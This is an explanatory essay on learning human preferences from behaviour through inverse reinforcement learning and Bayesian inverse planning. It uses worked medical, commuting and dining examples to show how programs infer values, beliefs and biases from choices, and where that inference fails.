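# Learning human preferences from behaviour to help with high-stakes decisions

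## What is the proposal, and what must one know to follow it?

Learning human preferences from behaviour is a line of research in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program infers what a person values from their choices. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values. Most current uses are modest, such as shops and video sites predicting what customers will want next from what they have bought or watched. The long-term goal is a system that has learned a person's values well enough to help them with a grave decision of a kind they have never faced.

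Owain Evans, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, presented this goal in February 2016 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In the slides for the talk, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman wrote that the more systems understand our preferences, the more they can "help us make high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances". On the same slide they listed more immediate uses, such as recommending films, jobs and dates, and a scientific use, helping economists and psychologists learn how people weigh work against leisure, or their country against their friends and family.

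A film recommender has a long record of the kind of choices it must predict. A bad suggestion wastes an evening, and the recommender can use the viewer's next click to correct its estimate. Someone deciding whether to give a kidney to a brother has left no such record, and a program that misjudged their preferences could not learn from a second donation, because there won't be one.

Choosing a film also depends on little besides taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts choosing between two pieces of candy, which may depend simply on liking one more, with choosing a higher education, which depends on what the chooser believes each course will lead to and how she values those consequences. A program that observes her enrolling in law school has to infer her beliefs and her values separately from a choice that depends on both.

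The proposal also aims to learn what people value, whereas a shop profits from correctly predicting the next purchase, whatever the buyer's reasons. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the paper behind the talk, describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that predicts that this person will smoke tomorrow will nearly always be right, but it may still have missed what they value.

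Choosing a job or a partner is on the near-term list, even though both are important decisions. These uses are nearer because the system only proposes candidates, and the person learns much more at the interview or dinner before committing to anything.

### The vocabulary

A **preference** is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, whether or not the person can state it. For example, someone might prefer spending Sunday in the garden to going to a football match. A preference between objects depends on what the person means to do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth or a shelter. A program that records her purchase of wood still has to guess that she wanted it for warmth.

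A **utility function** gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person prefers. The numbers can also express how much one thing is worth against another, which a bare ranking cannot. Suppose a woman would rather arrive at a dinner on time than twenty minutes late, and rather late than not at all. The train will certainly make her late. The car will get her there on time with probability *p*, and otherwise she will sit in traffic and miss the dinner. Give arriving on time a utility of 1 and missing the dinner a utility of 0. The expected utility of the car, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is then

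*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

If she is indifferent between car and train when *p* is 0.9, then arriving late has a utility of 0.9 for her. A friend with the same ranking may hate lateness so much that he is indifferent when *p* is 0.4. On an evening when *p* is 0.7, she should take the train and he should take the car. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, developed this way of using gambles to measure the strength of preferences. The values 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes are arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, and only comparisons between differences are meaningful.

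High-stakes decisions are nearly always gambles of this form. Two patients may both rank a cure above life with chronic pain, and that life above death. On a scale where death is 0 and a cure is 1, an operation that cures eight patients in ten and kills the other two has an expected utility of 0.8. It suits a patient only if they place life with the pain below 0.8. The two patients may differ on this, so a system that has learned only their ranking cannot advise either of them.

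Such numbers exist only for someone who can compare any two outcomes and whose comparisons do not run in a circle. Real people's rankings can have gaps in the most serious decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may be unable to tell whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend.

A **reward function** is a utility function in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It assigns a number to each action in each state of the world, and the program is trained to make the total large over time. For driving, the function might add a little for every mile towards the destination and subtract for tailgating or harsh braking. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how a self-driving car could learn the weights of these features from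 records of human driving, so engineers don't have to guess how many minutes of delay are as bad as a sudden stop.

A **revealed preference** is one that an observer infers from a choice. Someone who takes an apple from a bowl that also holds an orange reveals that they rank the apple at least as high as the orange. A **stated preference** is one that a person reports, in conversation or in a survey. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an article based on an interview with Evans, mentions people who say at bedtime that they want to get up early and exercise. On a cold morning many of them stay in bed, so their revealed preference contradicts their stated one. Neither is automatically better evidence of what they want, because they may have been weak-willed in the morning or had too flattering a view of themselves the night before.

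Asking people about their preferences has another limit, which explains part of the interest in behaviour. People act on preferences that they cannot report in numbers. In their slides, Evans and colleagues give the examples of driving and planning a holiday in detail. Few drivers could say how many seconds they would give up to keep a safe gap, though the way they drive gives some indication. Observing behaviour is also limited, because people have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize or another. Asking may be the only way to learn those preferences.

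### High stakes and novelty

The slide doesn't define "high-stakes" or "novel", and the two are easy to confuse. A decision is high-stakes if its bad outcomes are severe and hard to reverse. A situation is novel if it is unlike those in which someone observed the person's choices.

A mountain guide decides every winter morning whether to lead her clients across a slope that might avalanche. A mistake can be fatal, but a program with a record of her decisions over ten winters would have hundreds of examples much like the next one. Her decision is therefore high-stakes but not novel. A man ordering Ethiopian food for the first time faces a novel decision with low stakes. Nothing he has ordered before is much like what is on the menu, and the worst that can happen is that he doesn't eat his meal.

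Suppose that a singer learns she has cancer of the larynx. Surgery offers the better chance of survival, but she will lose her voice. Radiation may spare her voice, but with a greater risk that the cancer returns. She has never knowingly traded anything against years of life, and she cannot try one treatment, then undo it and choose again. Evans's sentence is about decisions like this.

Both properties come in degrees, and novelty depends on the record as well as on the person. If the singer had nursed her father through the same disease, the choice might be fairly familiar to her and still wholly novel to a program that had seen only her shopping and her calendar. The two properties also tend to arrive together. People buy bread every week and choose a cancer treatment once, if ever, so the decisions with the most at stake are often those for which past behaviour offers the fewest close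 precedents. (The guide is an exception because grave decisions are her job.)

### Informing, recommending, deciding

How much harm a wrong estimate of someone's values can do depends on what the system does with it. For example, a seventy-year-old widow might be wondering whether to sell her house and move abroad to live near her daughter. A system that *informs* her might point out that for ten years she has chosen time with her family over money whenever she had to choose between them, but has also turned down every invitation that would have taken her away from home for more than a week. It might add that the move would bring these two habits into conflict. She can compare this account with her own view of herself, and she still weighs the considerations herself.

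A system that *recommends* also does the weighing, and advises her to sell. She can refuse, but if she can't follow how the system got from her past to its advice, she has little basis for deciding whether to. A system that *decides* puts the house on the market. That sounds outlandish for a healthy adult, but the case of an unconscious patient is different, because somebody has to choose a treatment and the patient can't choose or object.

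Evans's phrase "help us make" most naturally covers informing and recommending. He told Davey that people will want AI systems that reason through their decisions better than they can themselves, recognise when a decision is biased, and "help us better pursue our long-term preferences". Such systems would sometimes suggest things that look bad at first. In one of the article's examples, an AI recommends a slightly longer, calmer route to someone driving to a first date, but the anxious driver takes the fast road anyway. People are most inclined to dismiss advice when it differs from what they would have done alone, which is also when it is most valuable.

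One response is to make the reasoning easier to follow. Evans and his co-author, Andreas Stuhlmüller, went on to study factored cognition, which breaks hard thinking into steps small enough for a person to understand and check. Evans was unsure how widely this would work, since people often rely on intuitions that do not break down into steps.

In practice, a recommendation can also become a decision. YouTube's autoplay queue is nominally a list of suggestions, yet the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. Davey recounts how Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar at the University of North Carolina, watched videos of Trump rallies for her research and then found white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial in her queue. She hadn't asked for such videos. An algorithm that YouTube had tuned to keep people watching had inferred her preferences from her clicks. A ranked list of treatments in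 a hospital might work in much the same way if the top entry goes ahead because an exhausted family doesn't have the strength to question it.

### Where the idea came from

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before anyone proposed that computers do it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, to remove mental states from economics. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They use observed choices to infer how a person ranks the options, and to test whether the choices are consistent enough to come from a single ranking.

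Philosophers and economists still dispute whether preferences are anything more than choices, and Evans's goal leans towards the view that they are. If a preference were only a summary of past choices, it would be hard to see how anyone could use it to learn about a choice unlike any of them. In their slides, Evans and colleagues wrote about learning the "enduring cause" of behaviour, meaning the utility or reward function, as opposed to its "contingent effects". They hoped that the cause would stay the same when circumstances changed.

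In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the task of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. The task is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and finds behaviour that maximises them. They suggested that a machine might use this method to learn a skill by watching an expert, and that a scientist might use it to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. They also found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the field still faces. To choose among these functions, they used a rule of thumb that favours those that most sharply separate the observed behaviour from worse alternatives.

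Evans's own project began from the fact that people do not behave optimally. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, supported it under the title "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, gives the recommended sum as $227,212 and reprints the project summary. In it, the researchers wrote that existing algorithms assume humans always plan and act optimally, whereas people plan worse routes than Google Maps and put off what they mean to do. They proposed to develop algorithms that would learn preferences despite these failings, and to test the results against people's own judgements about what they prefer. The project's first product was the 2015 paper, which describes a program that estimates a person's preferences together with their false beliefs and lapses of self-control.

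The summary also raised the much bigger question of whether this approach could enable an AI to learn "the entirety of human ...". Helping with a single decision requires less. To advise the singer, a system needs to know how much she values her voice, her remaining years and her family, but not her views on architecture. This narrows the task less than it seems to, because in a novel situation it may be hard to tell in advance which of her values the decision will involve.

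By October 2018 Evans was guarded about the outcome. He told Davey that the work had laid out the problem more precisely than anyone had before, and that one of the results "in a sense is realizing that this is very difficult". He gave the example of a person who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a last-minute invitation to a party. This may be a lapse, or the person may value living for the moment, and Evans did not see how a system trained by inverse reinforcement learning alone would tell which explanation is right.

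## Why would a model of values help with new decisions?

Evans and colleagues state the long-term goal in one sentence of their slides and offer little argument for it. The case for the goal rests on at least five arguments, and someone could accept some and reject others.

### Values carry over to new choices

The main argument is that values cause behaviour and stay the same when circumstances change. Suppose that a woman with a chronic illness has made many decisions about her treatment over the years. Her choices show that she would give up one month of life to avoid ten days in hospital. The simplest utility function that fits them is

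*U* = *m* − *d*/10,

where *m* is the number of months that a treatment adds to her life and *d* is the number of days it keeps her in hospital. Her doctors now offer a new treatment that adds six months and takes 90 days in hospital. Those days weigh as much as nine months of life, so *U* is 6 − 9 = −3, and the model predicts that she will refuse, though she has never considered this treatment before.

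A program that only copied the woman's past behaviour would have no example of this decision to copy. The usual copying method, behavioural cloning, learns which action a person takes in each situation. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines a basic version that repeats the person's actions in familiar situations and picks at random in all others, so it would choose at random for her. A better version might copy her choice in the most similar past case. But if she once refused twenty days in hospital for one extra month, and once accepted five days for one month, it is not obvious which case the new treatment resembles more. To decide, the program needs a measure of how she weighs days in hospital against extra months, which the utility function provides.

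Even a slight change in the environment can make a copied rule of behaviour useless, while the reward function behind it still applies. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes this point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The prediction also assumes that the ninetieth day in hospital is as bad as the first, which her choices may not support. If she gets used to the ward, and each day after the tenth bothers her half as much, the whole stay is as bad for her as losing five months (one for the first ten days and four for the other eighty), so she should accept. If she has never faced a choice about more than ten days, her past choices can't show which assumption is right.

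Economists have tested this kind of prediction on real decisions. In the early 1970s, planners in San Francisco wanted to know how many commuters would use BART, an electric rail system then under construction. The standard "gravity" models estimated traffic between two districts from their sizes and the travel time between them, so they were little help in predicting the use of a new form of transport. The economist Daniel McFadden, who describes the project in ACCESS Magazine, surveyed individual commuters and modelled how their choices depended on features such as cost, waiting time and the distance to a stop. He could then represent BART as a new combination of these features. He forecast that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

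The match was partly luck. McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and the number who would take the bus. According to ACCESS (2002), buses took 12.2% of trips, against a forecast of 14.9%, and people driving alone made up 59.9%, against a forecast of 55.8%. These are also shares of a whole population, in which one commuter's surprising choice can cancel out another's, whereas a prediction about one patient's single decision has no other choices to average over.

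Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, ran a similar test when Boston changed which schools families could apply to. A typical applicant to the first of two kindergarten years kept nine options, lost sixteen and gained three. Before the change, Pathak and Shi published forecasts from choice models fitted to families' earlier rankings, and others from a simple rule that families prefer schools with better test results and, among similar schools, the nearest. The choice models did not consistently beat the rule. However, most of the models' errors came from wrong forecasts of who would apply, and the models did consistently beat the rule once Pathak and Shi entered the actual applicants. Refitting the models to the new choices did not significantly improve them, which suggests that families' preferences had stayed much the same.

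Neither test compared a model of preferences with a machine-learning program that looks for any pattern in past choices. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison using data from 44 groups of people, who had reported what guaranteed sum they would value as much as each of various lotteries. When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same group, two machine-learning algorithms slightly outperformed two economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. When they trained on one group and tested on another, the economic models were more reliable. The researchers divided each method's error by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve on the new group. The 5th percentile of this ratio was 1.02 for both cumulative prospect theory, one of the economic models, and a random forest, one of the algorithms. The 95th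 percentile was 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest, so the random forest did much worse in the cases where it transferred badly.

This gap nearly disappeared when all the groups had faced the same lotteries. The economic models' advantage therefore depended on the options being new, not just the people, as one would expect from the transfer argument. But cumulative prospect theory includes a distorted perception of probabilities as well as a utility function, so we cannot tell from its success which part of a choice expresses what someone values. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025), who co-wrote the lottery study, cites a similar result about conditional cash payments to families and adds that more evidence is needed to establish how widely such results apply.

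### Limits on transfer

Researchers have also studied mathematically when a learned reward function can be used in a new situation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that transfer to a new starting point is guaranteed, but that for the standard choice models there is no such guarantee when actions have new consequences, because reward functions that fit the same behaviour may then recommend different actions. The woman has a new starting point if she faces a familiar treatment at a worse stage of her illness, whereas the consequences are new if the treatment itself works differently. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail even when the new consequences are very similar to the old ones.

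Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach more hopeful results under stronger assumptions, including a bounded set of candidate reward functions. Observing an expert in one environment can then be enough to learn a reward function that still applies when the consequences of actions change slightly. Observing experts with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments can be enough for any change in consequences.

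They also give an example of two environments that are not different enough. In both, the experts' actions make almost no difference to what happens next, so the experts act almost at random. A reward function with the wrong sign, which treats what the experts want as what they want to avoid, fits this behaviour nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, a program using that reward function would steer away from the state the experts prefer. Similarly, if a patient gets the same dinner whatever she ticks on the menu, her ticks are consistent with both loving and hating fish.

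One remedy is to choose the environments deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes a program that selects the environment in which it would learn most from the next demonstration. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward function. This suits a robotics laboratory, where researchers can change the weight of an object and ask the operator to try again, but they can't rearrange a patient's life to find out what she would give up.

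Villin and colleagues also point out that no amount of data can reveal the reward of a state that the expert could never reach. Suppose that the woman's doctors offer another treatment, which would leave her unable to speak. The utility function now needs a third term:

*U* = *m* − *d*/10 − *ws*.

Here *s* is 1 if she loses her speech and 0 if she keeps it, and *w* is how many months of life her speech is worth to her. In every recorded choice *s* was 0, so the last term was also 0. The model therefore fits her choices equally well whether *w* is 0, 5 or 500, and ten thousand more choices about hospital stays would not help estimate *w*.

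A programmer who never thought of speech would in effect have set *w* to 0. Suppose this treatment adds twelve months and takes twenty days in hospital. The program would score it at 12 − 2 = 10 and recommend it. If her speech is worth fifteen months to her, the correct score is 10 − 15 = −5. To do better, the program would have to ask her, or assume she resembles other people who have faced a similar choice.

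### Preferences that people cannot report in numbers

The woman's choices imply that one day in hospital is as bad for her as losing three days of life, but few people could state such a trade-off to a doctor. Evans and colleagues saw this as a reason to learn preferences from behaviour.

This is a stronger argument against asking people for numbers than against asking them questions at all. A doctor can describe two treatments, ask which one the woman would take, and vary the length of the hospital stay until she hesitates. Her answers give a rate of exchange that she never had to put into words. McFadden writes in ACCESS Magazine that economists have since learned to ask people much more about carefully constructed hypothetical choices, and that this greatly improves forecasts of demand for new products.

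Numbers inferred from behaviour can also mislead. McFadden notes that people are more sensitive to parking charges than to the depreciation of their cars. A program that inferred their values directly from their trips would estimate that they mind paying a dollar for parking more than losing a dollar of resale value. More likely, they notice the parking charge but overlook the depreciation.

### Weighing more than a person can

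A machine might also help by doing the calculation better. In an example from the slides of Evans and colleagues, John, a hiker, chooses between a short peak and a tall one that is more spectacular but carries a small risk of death or injury. John knows the risk, but he judges the climb by imagining a limited number of ways it could go. If he imagines ten and the risk is one in a hundred, there is a 90% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) that none of them includes an accident, and he will then plan as if the climb were safe. A computer can weight the accident by its exact probability, and can do the same for a hundred possible treatments.

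The slides also describe myopia, in which a person ignores everything after a certain point in the future. A patient might compare two operations by the first month of recovery and ignore the following ten years. A system could compare them over the whole period and still judge the results by the patient's own values.

This argument is convincing about calculation, but a good calculation needs correct facts as well as correct values. Pathak and Shi found that in Boston, forecasts of who would apply caused more problems than the models of what families wanted. Similarly, even with an exact measure of how much the woman dislikes hospital, a system will give her bad advice if its estimate of how long she will have to stay is wrong.

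### Helping people overcome their biases

If John climbs the tall peak, a program that assumes he weighed the risk correctly has to conclude that the view is worth the risk to him. A program that allows for his limited imagination can also consider that he overlooked the danger, in which case a warning might change his mind. By separating values from biases, a system could help people get more of what they want instead of predicting and encouraging their mistakes.

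In one test, a program that Evans and colleagues built to infer preferences from behaviour observed a simulated person who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that this person prefers donuts. The program allowed for the possibility that the person preferred the café and set out for it, but gave in to temptation when passing the donut shop. It estimated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A system based on this conclusion could suggest a route that avoids the donut shop.

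However, a probability of 0.59 is not far from a coin toss. It might justify mentioning another route to lunch, but not dismissing a patient's refusal of treatment as a lapse. The figure also depends on how much random error the researchers assume in advance, and it rises when they assume large random errors are less likely. The program counts the preference for the café as the real one because its designers chose to treat giving in to temptation as a bias, and it is disputed whether behaviour alone can justify that choice.

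### Delegation

The last argument is that when people hand decisions over to an AI system, its skill at planning benefits them only if it plans for what they value. Suppose a man moving abroad hires a letting agent to find a tenant for his house. He wants a quiet family who will look after the garden, but the agent thinks only about the rent. The better she is at her job, the more likely he is to end up with the highest bidder. As AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision, people have fewer chances to notice and correct a mistaken goal.

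This shows that such a system must get people's values from somewhere, but not that behaviour is the best source. The landlord could tell the agent about the garden. It also gives no reason to delegate decisions to a system. The woman choosing a treatment can decide for herself, and may only want a system to explain her options clearly.

### Asking, copying and following rules

A doctor can learn more about how much the woman values her speech from one conversation than from her entire medical history. The woman can also explain that she turned down an earlier treatment because her son was getting married that month. But the doctor cannot ask her if she is unconscious, and her answers may depend on how the doctor describes the options. Asking works best together with a record of her choices, which can reveal trade-offs she finds hard to describe and give her something specific to confirm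 or reject.

Instead of modelling a patient's values, a system could copy experts, for example by recommending what oncologists have recommended to similar patients. A treatment that is new to the patient may be routine for oncologists, so their past decisions cover many situations that hers do not. Copying also avoids having to choose between reward functions that fit the same behaviour, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as an inherent difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. But the system would learn what doctors usually advise, and this patient may dislike hospital far more than most of theirs do. It would also have no experts to copy when a treatment is new to everyone.

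Written rules are the easiest to check in advance. The woman might sign a statement refusing any treatment that takes more than sixty days in hospital, and her family and doctors would know what to expect. Rules can also predict well. In one of the two Boston school grades, the simple rule did as well as the choice models. But the person who writes the rules cannot foresee every case. If a treatment took seventy days and added twenty years to her life, she would probably want to withdraw her statement. A model of her values would handle that case easily, as long as the choice involved only months of life and days in hospital. If a treatment could make her lose her speech, a rule requiring the doctors to ask her first would be safer than the model.

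### Four conditions

The case for relying on a model of someone's values depends on four conditions. One is that values can be separated from error. If the woman has been avoiding hospital because of a phobia she would like to overcome, the rate of ten days to a month partly measures her phobia. A system that used this rate would contribute to her losing six months of life because of the phobia.

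Her values must also exist before the decision. She may have no settled view about spending 90 days in hospital until she has visited the ward and talked to her daughter. In that case, the program can't learn her preference beforehand, however much data it has, because she hasn't formed one yet.

The values the program has learned must also cover the outcomes of the new decision. Knowing how she values months and hospital days was enough for the first treatment, but not for the one that would take away her speech.

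Finally, small errors in the learned values must have only small effects, as they do for the first treatment. Suppose she would give up a month of life only to avoid at least sixteen days in hospital, rather than the ten that the program inferred. The 90 days in hospital would then be as bad for her as losing about 5.6 months of life, so she should accept the treatment, and the program wrongly predicts that she would refuse. But if she follows its advice, she loses the equivalent of only about eleven days of life. The effect can be much larger when a system searches through thousands of possible plans, because the plan that scores highest may be the one whose value the system has overestimated most.

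## How can a program infer values from choices?

To infer values from choices, a program has to work backwards. It assumes a way that values lead to actions, then calculates which values would best explain the actions it has observed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare this to vision in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Computer graphics turns a description of solid objects into a flat image, and the brain does the reverse, working out the objects from the image. Many arrangements of objects could produce the same image, so the brain has to rely on what it already knows about the world.

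The same action can fit more than one goal. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a woman walking down the street suddenly stops, turns and runs in the opposite direction. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Someone who saw only her path would have to guess her goal from what people usually want.

### Ruling out utility functions

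One approach is to rule out every utility function that would make an observed choice a mistake. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) developed an early version in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. In *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) explain that if a person is rational, the option she chose must have had a higher expected utility than the alternatives, so each choice gives an inequality that her utility function has to satisfy.

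Take the woman with the chronic illness again, and suppose that a program doesn't yet know how many days in hospital are as bad for her as losing a month of life. Call this number *r*, so that

*U* = *m* − *d*/*r*.

The patient once refused twenty days in hospital for one extra month of life. If that was rational, 1 − 20/*r* is negative, so *r*, the number of hospital days that would just offset an extra month for her, is below 20. She once accepted five days for one month, so *r* is above 5. The new treatment adds six months and takes 90 days, so it is worth having only if *r* is above 15. Her two choices only place *r* between 5 and 20, so they don't settle whether the treatment is worth it to her.

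Chajewska and her co-authors filled such gaps with a prior, the set of probabilities that the program starts with. According to a survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), they updated the prior using the observed choices and then drew a utility function at random from the resulting distribution. If the prior makes every value of *r* between 5 and 20 equally likely, the program calculates a one in three chance that the woman will accept the treatment.

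Strict inequalities stop working as soon as someone chooses inconsistently. Suppose the woman once accepted 25 days in hospital in exchange for one month, because she misheard the doctor. Then *r* would have to be both above 25 and below 20. Hansen and colleagues point out that a rational agent would act differently in identical situations only if the options were equally good or its behaviour had changed over time. Real people also get tired and distracted, so a program that observes them has to allow for errors.

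### Bayesian inverse planning

Bayesian inverse planning makes some utility functions less probable instead of ruling them out. The program begins with a prior, which gives each candidate utility function a probability before any choices come in. It also has a choice model, which gives the probability of each action for someone with a given utility function. When the program observes an action, it multiplies the prior probability of each candidate by the probability that a person with that utility function would have acted this way:

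P(*U* | choices) ∝ P(choices | *U*) × P(*U*).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, the probabilities updated to account for the choices. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) used this method to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas Ng and Russell had selected a single one.

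The most common choice model is **softmax choice**, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. Evans and colleagues write it as

C(*a*; *s*) ∝ exp(α · EU*ₛ*[*a*]).

Here C(*a*; *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, and EU is the expected utility of that action to them. To get the probabilities, the program calculates the right-hand side for every available action and divides each result by the sum of all the results. α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, they choose at random, and as α grows towards infinity, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1.

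Suppose a diner eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The program considers only two possibilities, that the diner prefers the donut shop or the café, and initially gives each a probability of 50%. In both cases, the preferred place is better by one unit of utility. With α equal to 1, the diner goes to the preferred place 73% of the time. If they prefer the donut shop, the probability of these three choices is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.144. If they prefer the café, it is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.053. The probability that they prefer the café is therefore 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.144), or about 27%.

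The answer depends heavily on α:

| α | How often the diner goes to the preferred place | Probability that they prefer the café |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.7% |

One extra visit to the donut shop is nearly conclusive evidence of what the diner prefers if they almost never make mistakes, but their choices provide no evidence if they choose at random.

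To predict the next meal, the program averages over what the diner might prefer. With α equal to 1, there is a 73% chance that they prefer donuts, and if so they will choose donuts 73% of the time. There is a 27% chance that they prefer the café, and if so they will choose donuts 27% of the time. The overall chance that they choose donuts is 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27, or about 61%. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum use the same averaging to predict choices between options that a person has never faced.

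The program can't find α by watching the diner choose between the same two places. Doubling α while halving the difference in utility leaves every probability unchanged, so a careless person with a strong preference looks just like a careful person with a weak one. Researchers have to fix α or give it a prior. Bergen and colleagues set their version of α to 15 because that value suited their data.

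### What softmax assumes about mistakes

Softmax choice treats mistakes as random, so they should even out over a long record. Suppose the diner keeps the same habits for thirty meals, eating twenty at the donut shop and ten at the café. With α still at 1, the probability that they prefer the café falls from 27% to about one in 22,000. If the diner wants to eat at the café but gives in to temptation two times out of three, more observations will make the program assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

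Softmax choice also implies that people rarely make serious mistakes. When two options differ by one unit of utility, a person with α equal to 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time. When they differ by ten units, the person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. This is often reasonable, since most people think harder about buying a house than about buying a sandwich. But suppose a patient refuses an operation because he has misheard a risk of one in a thousand as one in ten. Suppose also that a program assumes he understood the risk, and that the operation would leave him either ten units better off or ten units worse off. The program would then treat his refusal as near proof that he is better off without the operation. A program that assumes softmax choice therefore draws its most confident conclusions from single choices when the stakes are high, even though people may be more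 likely to misunderstand a decision they have never made before.

### Utility functions with structure

The prior also determines how a program generalises from one choice to another. Someone who already has a bicycle frame wants two wheels, but a third and fourth wheel are worth little to her. If a program adds up the value of each part, it will predict from her choice of wheels that she wants more of them. Bergen and colleagues therefore gave their program several forms of utility function. One form adds up the values of goods that can replace one another, like two brands of cherry soda. Another is for goods that are useful only in a fixed proportion, like frames and wheels.

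In one of their scenarios, John chooses a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise. The next year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on a cruise. If the values of the days simply add up, his first choice shows that a beach day is worth less to him than two cruise days. But his next choice depends on whether a beach day is worth more than one cruise day, which the program can't tell from the first. If he instead needs beach and cruise days in a fixed proportion, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame, then any proportion that explains his first choice also makes five days of each the better holiday. Whether the program can predict his second choice from his first therefore depends on the form of utility function it assumes.

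Bergen and colleagues gave 480 people scenarios like this and asked which option the person should take. The answers changed with the kind of goods, as the researchers expected. For goods needed in a fixed proportion, the matching utility function fitted people's answers best in three scenarios out of four. However, simple rules of thumb, such as always taking more of whichever good the person seems to prefer, fitted about as well. The participants noticed how the goods worked together, but the experiment gives little evidence that they calculated utilities.

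### False beliefs and temptation

Baker and colleagues applied inverse planning to animated figures moving through simple mazes, and assumed that each figure knew its surroundings completely. Evans and colleagues' model allows for false beliefs. It represents how likely a person thinks it is that, for example, a noodle shop is open, and calculates expected utility from these probabilities instead of the true ones. When the person sees something new, such as a sign on the door, the model updates their beliefs.

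Their model also includes hyperbolic discounting, a standard description of temptation in psychology and economics. It multiplies the utility of an outcome *d* steps in the future by

1 / (1 + *kd*),

where *k* measures how impatient the person is. The slides give the example of someone choosing between $70 after seven days and $80 after eight. If *k* is 1, the $70 is worth 70/8, or $8.75, to them today, and the $80 is worth 80/9, or $8.89, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the seventh day, the $70 is worth its full value, but the $80 is still a day away and is worth only $40. They change their mind and take the $70. Someone who discounts the future by the same percentage each day would never switch in this way, because the passing of seven days would reduce both delays equally and leave the ratio between the two values unchanged.

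How such a person plans depends on whether they expect the switch. A **Naive** planner assumes their future self will weigh things as they do now, while a **Sophisticated** planner correctly predicts that they will change their mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a map of a neighbourhood that has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The shortest route to the café passes one donut shop, and the other branch is slightly closer to the start.

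Suppose that a donut is worth 6 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 15, and that *k* is 1. The nearer donut shop is three steps away. The café is six steps away, and the donut shop on the way to it is four steps away. At the start, the café is worth 15/7, or about 2.1, and the nearer donut shop is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop on the way, the donut is worth 6, but the café is still two steps away and is worth 15/3, or 5. Alice is a Naive planner, so she did not expect this, and she eats the donut.

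Beth has the same utilities and the same impatience, but she is a Sophisticated planner. She predicts that the short route would end at the donut shop on the way, which is worth only 6/5, or 1.2, from where she stands. A longer route of eight steps avoids that shop and makes the café worth 15/9, or about 1.7. The nearer donut shop is worth only 1.5, so she takes the longer route and eats at the café. Evans and colleagues' own version also gives each restaurant a second utility one step after arrival, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regretted soon afterwards.

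### Inferring everything at once

The program receives only the path, and must infer the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and reliability, and whether the person is Naive, Sophisticated or does not discount the future at all. For each combination, it calculates how likely the person would be to take the observed path. It multiplies this by the combination's prior probability, which Evans and colleagues set to be equal across a limited range, and rescales the results to sum to one. To find the probability that the person prefers the café, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the café has the higher utility.

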